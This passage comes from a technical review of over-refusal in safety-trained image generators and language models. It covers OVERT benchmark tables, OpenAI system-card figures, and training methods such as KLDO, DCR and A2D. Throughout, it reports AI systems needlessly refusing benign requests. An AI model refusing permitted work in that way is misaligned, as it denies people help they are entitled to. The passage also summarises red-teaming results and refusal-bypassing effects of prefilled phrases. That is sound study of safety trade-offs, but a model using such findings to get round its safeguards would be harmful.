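- For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, they added an external safety checker and counted every picture that it flagged.

The next table gives the percentage of benign prompts that each system refused. The developers released these systems in 2023 and 2024, and the figures do not describe their current products.

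| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, API | DALL-E 3, web | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Public information on organisations | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
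| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical and unsafe actions | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |

Labelling errors cannot explain the high refusal rates, but they could explain much of the lowest ones. About 7% of the self-harm prompts that Gemini labelled benign were harmful, and DALL-E 3 refused only 9 to 10% of the prompts in that category. The later Chameleon step probably kept a larger share of the mislabelled prompts, because a model is more likely to refuse them.

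The "benign" label also depends on OVERT's own policy. One prompt labelled benign describes a teenager in a library researching how adult films influence expectations of relationships, which a cautious developer might choose to refuse. OVERT also treats classroom use of copyrighted characters as fair use, which some companies may not accept. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no definition suits everyone and show that changing the instructions to Gemini produces a version of the benchmark for a stricter policy.

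### Does more safety mean more refusals?

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often each system responded safely to a harmful prompt, either by refusing or by producing a picture that at least two of three vision-language models classified as harmless.

| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
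| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, web | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

The reported Spearman rank correlation between over-refusal and safety is 0.898, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the systems identically. This figure cannot come from the five rows above, which give a correlation of 0.70. It was probably calculated from 20 points, one for each system in each of four broad groups of categories, because averaging the published rates within those groups gives about 0.91.

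The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks for what Cheng and colleagues call a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness. Three systems that ignored the prompt and refused at random, at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, would each refuse harmful and benign prompts equally often. The correlation across them would be 1, although none of them could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A high correlation can therefore arise simply because some systems refuse more readily than others. It doesn't measure how many more benign requests a developer would have to refuse for a given gain in safety.

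The gap between the two refusal rates better indicates how well a system distinguishes the prompts. It is 39 percentage points for the DALL-E 3 API, 25 for the web version, and 19 to 20 for Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro. The API refused fewer benign prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and responded safely to more harmful ones, so a better balance was possible for at least those two systems.

The safety scores depend heavily on whether the judges saw the prompt. In the main test, the vision-language models acting as judges saw both the prompt and the picture. When they saw only the picture, the rate of safe responses rose from 19.5% to 70.7% for Stable Diffusion and from 57.5% to 83.7% for Imagen 3. A picture of people around a table with blueprints looks innocent unless the viewer knows that the prompt described an arson plot. Whether such a picture counts as unsafe is partly a policy choice,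 and that choice affects how strong the trade-off appears.

Some refusals made little sense under any content policy. In the illegal-activities category, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the benign prompts but only 58.4% of their harmful counterparts. DALL-E 3 on the web refused 74% of the benign prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, though with 100 prompts of each kind, that gap could be due to chance. In one pair, a video-game scene about planning heroin smuggling led to a refusal, while a realistic scene of people planning the same crime did not. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of serious flaws in the refusal mechanisms. The choice of prompts may have contributed, because the benign prompts in this category were selected from those Chameleon had refused every time, while the harmful versions were not selected this way.

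### Why rewriting prompts did not solve the problem

A system can try to avoid a needless refusal by rewording the prompt before generating the image. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini do this for prompts in two categories, sexual content and illegal activities. Gemini sometimes kept the sensitive words and added a safe context, such as an educational purpose, and sometimes replaced them with neutral words, which often changed what the user had asked for. Human raters judged that the new prompt kept the original meaning in 66.2% of cases for sexual content and 44.0% for illegal activities.

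Refusals fell after rewriting, in some cases almost to zero. A rewritten request may no longer ask for the picture the user wanted, so the next table also gives the largest possible share of requests that were accepted with their meaning intact. This is the smaller of the share accepted after rewriting and the share that kept its meaning.

| Category and system | Accepted before | Accepted after | Accepted with meaning intact, at most |
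|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, Imagen 3 | 32.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Sexual content, DALL-E 3 web | 63.5% | 93.0% | 66.2% |
| Sexual content, FLUX1.1 Pro | 38.0% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Illegal activities, Imagen 3 | 52.0% | 98.0% | 44.0% |
| Illegal activities, DALL-E 3 web | 26.0% | 97.0% | 44.0% |
| Illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro | 27.5% | 54.0% | 44.0% |

Rewriting prompts about illegal activities nearly eliminated refusals by Imagen 3, but fewer users could have got the picture they had described. For DALL-E 3 on sexual content, the possible gain from rewriting is less than three points. Rewriting only refused prompts would avoid harming accepted requests, but the refused prompts might still lose their meaning.

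### What OVERT says about causes

Cheng and colleagues left models fine-tuned for safety out of OVERT because, they said, such methods usually address isolated problems. OVERT therefore has no results for AlignGuard or any of the concept-erasure methods in the audits. It also counts only missing or fully masked images as refusals, so a model that draws the wrong thing for a benign prompt, as many audited models did, passes.

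The known safety mechanisms in the systems covered are mostly filters. FLUX1.1 Pro uses an external checker on finished pictures, according to Cheng and colleagues, which fits its pattern of refusing violent and sexual themes while allowing most privacy and copyright prompts. Imagen 3 and the DALL-E 3 API filter both text and pictures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has no built-in refusal mechanism, and its 2% refusal rate comes entirely from a checker that the testers added. That checker looks mainly for sexual content, so the low rate is not evidence that the system accurately separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

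The best clue to what causes these refusals is the difference between the two versions of DALL-E 3. The API refused 7.5% of benign prompts about individuals' privacy, while the web version refused 88%. If both use the same image model, its weights cannot explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website applies the same filters with stricter policies. The difference could also come from the language model that processes the user's message on the website, which can refuse a request before it reaches the image model.

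### OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes how requests are screened in the image generator that followed DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. A chat model reads the request first and, because of its safety training, can refuse to start the image generator. One set of filters then checks the prompt, and another checks the finished picture.

OpenAI measured unsafe output and over-refusal with the filters alone, and again with the chat model's refusals added. The test prompts came from red teamers (people hired to defeat the safeguards), automatically written conversations, and examples meant to represent real use. Each cell in the table gives the rate with filters alone, then the rate with both.

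| Test prompts | Unsafe output | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model's learned refusals more than doubled over-refusal and cut unsafe output by about a third. This is much better causal evidence than OVERT's, because the filters and the image generator stayed the same. It shows that safety training can make a deployed image product refuse harmless requests.

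However, this training taught a chat model when to decline requests, rather than teaching an image model what to draw. GPT-4o also generates images autoregressively, with each part based on the parts before it, rather than by diffusion. The comparison switches the chat model's refusals on or off as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of any KL term from that of the training examples or the reward.

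With all safeguards active, over-refusal was about 20 times as common on the red teamers' prompts as on the realistic ones (last row). A rate of 0.7% would still affect many people if a service handled millions of requests.

Some wrongful refusals result from a deliberate choice of threshold. When GPT-4o's image generator launched, OpenAI did not allow users to edit photographs of children, and it used a classifier to detect children in uploaded pictures. OpenAI set the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. In tests it found 97% of the photorealistic children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children were something else. It also failed to recognise 22% of the photorealistic adults as adults, so some adults would have been unable to edit pictures of themselves. Retraining the image model, with or without a KL penalty, would not change those refusals.

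### Newer models

The more recent documents reviewed here report less about over-refusal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives results for prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. In standard mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules, and the filters missed 27 of those, or 0.9% of all pictures. In thinking mode, where the model reasons before it draws, 464 of 6,944 pictures broke the rules, and the filters missed 58, or 0.8% of all pictures.

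OpenAI attributes the lower rate of forbidden images in thinking mode to training that teaches the model to turn an unsafe request into a safe one. This safe substitution is learned rather than imposed by a filter. If it spread to benign prompts, users would get a milder image than they asked for without being told, and a count of refusals would not include these cases. The system card gives no rate for wrongful refusals or unwanted substitutions, so readers cannot tell from it whether either is a problem.

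OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers two versions of the model. On a new set of adversarial prompts, unsafe images got past all the safeguards 1.09% of the time for the first version and 1.41% for the second. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%, and the differences could be due to chance. The first version's safeguards blocked 89.1% of prompts about sexual content.

This test counts a block as a success, which is reasonable because every prompt is meant to produce a forbidden image. But the card reports no test on benign prompts, so we can't tell how many harmless requests the safeguards block. According to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*, OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 and Images 2.6 on 4 November, so these figures are one version behind.

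Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) report detailed scores for picture quality but no rates for unsafe output or wrongful refusal. Both list supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and safety filters among the measures against harmful content. A refusal could therefore result from training, a filter or both.

### Tracing a refusal to its cause

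Users cannot tell from a black picture whether a filter or training produced it. FLUX1.1 Pro returns a black picture when its filter is triggered, and one version of AlignGuard learned to generate black pictures for unsafe prompts.

Repeating a refused request can help identify which component blocked it. A filter that checks only the prompt will usually give the same result every time, whereas a filter on finished pictures checks a new one at each attempt. If a picture filter flagged 60% of the pictures for some prompt, it would block ten attempts in a row only about 0.6% of the time. An unbroken run of refusals therefore suggests that the cause is the text filter, the chat model, or a picture filter that flags nearly every picture of that subject. A mixed record suggests the picture filter, but a chat model can also answer the same request differently each time.

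Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the filters and see whether they cause the refusals. With a closed product, only the developer can remove all of them. Google's customers can switch off some filters, and one customer, TKR_Josh, reported in *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem* that after doing so he still got stock replies that the model could not help, even directly after text saying it would make the picture. Someone replied with a guess that copyrighted material might have set off a filter.

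In another forum thread, *Nano Banana Pro*, users of Gemini 3 Pro Image complained that it blocked ordinary fashion pictures, including one of a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. They blamed the picture filter. Complaints like these can't establish how common such refusals are. The filter may have wrongly blocked a harmless picture, or the model may have drawn the couple with too little clothing, in which case the filter was right and the fault lies in the model's weights. Users don't see the blocked picture, so only someone with access to it can tell which happened.

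## Refusal training in language models, including diffusion language models

Researchers can see how safety training affects responses to harmless requests more easily in language models than in image models. Language models refuse with sentences such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which researchers can count. If they run a model without outside filters, they also know that every refusal comes from its weights, whereas the cause is uncertain in deployed image generators.

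KL divergence is also easier to measure. Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position they give every token in the vocabulary a probability. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

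Each term on the right is an ordinary sum over the vocabulary. The equality is exact because only one path leads to each answer. The matching sum for image models is only an upper bound.

### KLDO and the choice of training pairs

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that common alignment losses estimate how far apart the distributions of good ($p_+$) and bad ($p_-$) training answers are. KTO estimates their total-variation distance and BCO their Jensen–Shannon divergence. For DPO, they prove only a bound. They use KL divergence to compare these two distributions, not to hold a model near its reference or to match an anchor.

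None of these methods estimates KL, so they built one that does and called it KLDO. It starts from a standard formula,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_+\|p_-)=\sup_T\;\mathbb{E}_{p_+}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{p_-}[e^{T}],$$

where $T$ can be any function that scores answers. KLDO uses $T=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and trains the model to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The best model is

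$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}\left(\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is again the exponential tilt, with $\log(p_+/p_-)$ as the reward. KLDO has no separate penalty for diverging from the reference model, but a large $\beta$ still keeps the trained model close to it.

The choice of training pairs matters more for over-refusal. For harmful prompts, the usual preference data and Haldar and colleagues' "compliance–refusal" data both pair a refusal with a harmful answer. For harmless prompts, preference data pair a good helpful answer with a weaker one, so neither answer is a refusal and the model gets no direct training signal about refusing. Compliance–refusal data instead pair the helpful answer with a stock refusal, which teaches the model not to refuse such prompts.

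Haldar and colleagues prove that an ideal model trained on compliance–refusal data separates safe from harmful prompts at least as well as one trained on preference data. The proof gives each prompt its own ideal distribution, so it can't show whether refusals spread from one prompt to another through shared weights. In their tests on Llama 3.2 1B, switching to compliance–refusal data cut KLDO's rate of harmful answers under attack from 22.1% to 10.8%, and cut the rates of three other methods by 30 to 59%. KLDO had the lowest rate on two of five models, and BCO had the lowest on the other three.

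For benign prompts, they measured only how often GPT-4o preferred one model's answers to another's on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. KLDO beat BCO on three models, by a wide margin on Gemma 2 2B, and lost narrowly on two. AlpacaEval is not designed to provoke needless refusals, so the experiment does not show whether compliance–refusal data reduce them, although reducing them would be the most natural reason to use such data.

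### Why refusals spread to harmless prompts

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* studies supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, with no KL penalty in the loss. The training set combined 20,000 ordinary instructions with 1,000 toxic prompts, each paired with a refusal. Over-refusal still appeared, so it can occur without a KL penalty.

The paper's explanation uses a first-order formula for how a training step on prompt $x$ with answer $y$ changes the output for another prompt $x'$:

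$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y),\qquad K(x',x)=J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the correction from the loss at the training prompt, and $A$ converts changes in the network's raw outputs into changes in log-probability. $J$ contains the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, as in the earlier argument about shared weights. If $K$ is large, training on $x$ also changes the answer to $x'$.

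The researchers estimated $K$ for the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the answer becomes a refusal. $K$ was high between toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes, such as "How to kill a python process", from the start of training to the end. The researchers also added up the probabilities of a list of stock refusals. For ordinary prompts, the total reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. Some phrases on the list are the beginnings of others, so the total counts some answers twice, which makes its trend more reliable than its level.

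The paper's remedy, DCR, adds a stage before refusal training. This stage pushes apart the network's internal representations of toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes at a middle layer, and leaves the later layers frozen. Its 250 look-alike prompts came from XSTest, which the paper also uses as a test benchmark, so the table leaves XSTest out. Each cell gives the average refusal rate on the other four sets of look-alikes, then the share of safe responses to toxic prompts.

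| Model | Refusal training | Look-alikes added to its data | DCR, then refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.5% / 72% | 22.5% / 77% | 11.8% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0% / 95% | 22.5% / 95% | 12.0% / 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.3% / 93% | 18.3% / 91% | 8.5% / 91% |

DCR roughly halved needless refusals while keeping safety about the same or better. It also reduced $K$ between the two groups of prompts, which supports the explanation better than a correlation would. Simply adding the look-alike prompts to the refusal training helped only one model. On Llama 3, however, DCR lowered accuracy on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred the DCR model's answers to those of the ordinary refusal-trained model only 46% of the time.

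It is surprising that adding correctly answered look-alikes did so little. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a reason. For a harmless prompt, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. Let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients of the losses that would teach each response, and $\bar g$ the combined gradient from the harmful examples. A small step along $-\bar g$ changes $m$ by

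$$\Delta m\approx\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{help}},\,\bar g\rangle.$$

The harmful examples therefore make a refusal more likely whenever their gradient resembles $g_{\text{refuse}}$ more than $g_{\text{help}}$. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Gradients from different harmful examples were also very similar, probably because their target answers are nearly the same. These gradients add up, whereas gradients from harmless examples point in many directions and partly cancel.

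Other work from 2026 also reduces the problem without removing it. Xue and colleagues trace the spread to shared wording, and got a better balance by accounting for that wording during training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) reports that training a model to reason before it answers helps, but that the reasoning often just confirms a response the model had already chosen.

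### A KL term on harmless examples only

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model with the KL penalty applied only to harmless prompts, as an earlier section suggested. It teaches Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. The training uses the ordinary imitation loss on harmful examples and forward KL from the frozen original model on harmless ones.

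One run used only refusals as training data, with no harmless examples and therefore no KL term. Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but refusals of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. That rise in refusals implies a forward KL divergence of at least 1.2 nats per prompt on average, so a KL term covering such prompts would have penalised it heavily.

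Other runs added harmless examples with the KL term. The model refused 15.2% of the XSTest prompts when the answers to these examples came from another source, and 5.2% when they came from Qwen3-8B itself. This fits the definition of forward KL, which averages over the reference model's outputs. With answers from elsewhere, the KL term measures closeness on text that the reference model would seldom write.

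Training on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, reduced refusals of the harmless prompts in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. It also reduced refusals of the harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%. Preserving answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones therefore made the model slightly less safe. Similarly, image models trained not to draw cats began to draw them again when they learned to keep drawing tigers.

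These results support using a KL term on harmless prompts but don't isolate its effect, because the KL term and the harmless examples were always introduced together. López-Ávila and colleagues also say that their datasets are not matched closely enough to establish causes. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) makes KL on benign data the main objective and refusal of unsafe prompts a constraint. It still adds a separate constraint against refusing safe prompts, which suggests that its designers did not expect the KL objective alone to prevent such refusals.

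### Measuring how deep safety training goes

KL can also serve as a measuring tool. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers written by another model. At each position $k$ of an answer they computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big),$$

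where the base model has had no safety training. A high value is desirable here, because it means that safety training has changed what the model would write next. The answers are fixed texts, so adding up these values does not give the reverse KL divergence between the two models.

For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. A few tokens are usually enough to produce a refusal, because text that opens with a refusal tends to continue as one. When they started the answers of a Llama 2 model without safety training with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful responses fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. But a safety-trained model is much less likely to refuse once its answer has begun in some other way.

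They then trained Llama 2 on examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. This raised the divergence at later positions and made several kinds of attack less effective. The model's AlpacaEval score fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, but needless refusals may be a larger problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a baseline called Deep Alignment, probably of this type, often refused 10% or more of benign queries.

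Qi and colleagues also used closeness as a training term, to protect safety during later fine-tuning. Their loss multiplies the usual gradient for each token by

$$w_t=2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

If fine-tuning has already made a token ten times as likely, the weight is 0.02 at $\beta_t=2$ and 0.89 at $\beta_t=0.1$. The paper sets $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the opening of an answer can hardly change. The same loss can be derived from reinforcement learning with a separate KL penalty for each token. The table shows the rate of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, with task scores in brackets. The rate before fine-tuning was 1.5%.

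| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% (51.7) | 3.2% (50.1) |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% (99.1) | 3.2% (98.5) |
| School mathematics | 3.3% (41.7) | 2.0% (37.4) |

The constraint preserved most of the safety but lowered performance slightly on two tasks and more on mathematics. It works because the reference is the safety-trained model. The fourth claim, that KL makes safety fragile, is about keeping a model close to an unsafe original. Using a safe model as the reference makes safety less fragile, although it would presumably also preserve that model's needless refusals.

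### Language models that fill in text in any order

Masked diffusion language models apply denoising to text. Training replaces a random share of an answer's tokens with a mask symbol, and the network learns to predict the original tokens from the rest. To write an answer, the model starts with every position masked and predicts all of them at once. It keeps a few of the predicted tokens, predicts the remaining ones again with those in place, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Asked for the capital of France, it might fill in "Paris" first and "The capital is" later. The decoding rule determines which positions to fill next, for example from left to right, at random, or wherever the model is most confident.

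The model therefore no longer chooses tokens in the order they appear in the text. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) adapted Qi and colleagues' measurement to this setting. They took 150 harmful prompts with answers from the base version of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, and revealed each answer one token at a time, in three different orders. At each step they computed the KL divergence between a safety-trained version's predictions for the next token and the base version's. The divergence was high in the earliest steps and soon dropped in all three orders.

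Some of that drop may be unrelated to safety, because missing words are easier to guess when more of the text is visible, and when two models are both nearly certain of the same word, their KL divergence is near zero. But the divergence stayed high in a model that Jeung and colleagues trained with their method, A2D, so the drop is not inevitable.

A2D masks parts of harmful answers and trains the model to predict an end-of-text marker at every masked position. For safe answers, the model learns to restore the original words. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy without a KL penalty, so KL is only measured here. Across five kinds of attack, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 60.2% to 6.8% for the model LLaDA and from 40.2% to 2.8% for the model Dream.

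The A2D models refused none of the safe prompts in XSTest, but results were more mixed on harder prompts from OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that look harmful. The next table shows how many of the 70 longest OR-Bench prompts each model answered. All three models had already received some safety training.

| Model | Before further training | Refusal examples only | Preference training | A2D |
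|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 39 | 18 | 31 | 33 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 32 | 20 | 14 | 38 |
| Dream | 10 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

LLaDA answers six fewer harmless prompts after A2D training, a difference that could be due to chance. It answers 21 fewer after training on refusal examples alone. A2D may do better mainly because its training data also include safe answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the end marker itself prevents refusals of harmless prompts.

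The probability of the end marker can also serve as an adjustable filter. Jeung and colleagues stopped LLaDA-1.5 before it wrote anything if the marker's probability at the first position exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 blocked 1.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Lowering it to 0.8 made refusals of harmful prompts faster but blocked somewhat more of the safe prompts.

### Refusals that fade during denoising

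In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of refusal words instead of KL. In LLaDA and Dream, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the leading candidates within the first 8% of denoising steps and near the start of the answer.

To separate the effects of time and position, researchers fixed a refusal phrase before denoising began and varied where it stood in the answer. Without the phrase, the base version of LLaDA gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts. The rate fell to 8% with the phrase at the start of the answer and 42% with it three quarters of the way through. Fixing a refusal early therefore reduces harmful answers even when the phrase appears late in the text, though it works best at the start. Early commitment to a compliant phrase had the opposite effect, making safety-trained models much less safe.

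Wang and colleagues also found refusal words among the leading candidates in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, although the model committed to one in only 4% of them. The refusal signal lasted 21 steps on average in safe answers and seven in unsafe ones. They conclude that many unsafe answers contain a refusal that fades before the model commits to it. The difference in duration is better evidence for this than the 98%, which is probably too high as a measure of near-refusals because their list of refusal words for LLaDA includes common words such as "but", "information" and "provide".

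The proposed remedy, RAEC, changes the decoding rule without changing the weights. If refusal words at an early position stay above a probability threshold for three steps and clearly outweigh compliant words, the decoder fixes the most likely refusal word in place. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5.3% for Dream.

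Accuracy on school mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a percentage point. Neither task contains harmless requests that look harmful, and Wang and colleagues set the threshold using programming problems, which are just as unlike such requests. A prompt about killing a Python process might well produce a brief refusal signal that ordinary decoding would let fade and RAEC would make permanent. The rule can also impair ordinary tasks, as accuracy on news classification fell from 82% to 77% when they let it act on the first 64 positions instead of the first eight.

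### Which findings apply to image models

The explanation of why refusals spread should hold for image models, because it requires only gradient training and shared weights. Researchers could test it by computing $K$ between unsafe and harmless prompts in a denoising network. The rates of over-refusal don't carry over to image models, partly because language models learn nearly the same refusal for every harmful prompt. An image model trained to return black pictures also has a single target, whereas one trained on a matching safe picture for each prompt has many. On Chen and colleagues' account, training on black pictures should therefore do more damage, as the AlignGuard experiments found.

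The finding that a few early words settle the outcome is harder to transfer to image models, because an image sampler revises the whole picture at every step, whereas the masked models described here keep a word once they have fixed it. Early steps do set the image's layout, so safety training might still act mainly at certain steps. Comparing the noise predictions of the original and safety-trained models at each step on unsafe prompts would show whether it does. The comparison should keep the factor that converts squared differences into KL, because omitting it could make the wrong steps look important.

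Qi and colleagues' constraint might also protect image models during later fine-tuning, with the safety-trained model as the reference, but it would need some adjustment. In language models, protecting the opening of harmless answers also protects refusals, because both begin at the same positions. Images have no such shared opening, so a penalty computed only on harmless images might miss changes on unsafe prompts. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a safety-trained image model on cartoons, as Kim and colleagues did, once with the penalty on harmless prompts only and once with it on both harmless and unsafe prompts.
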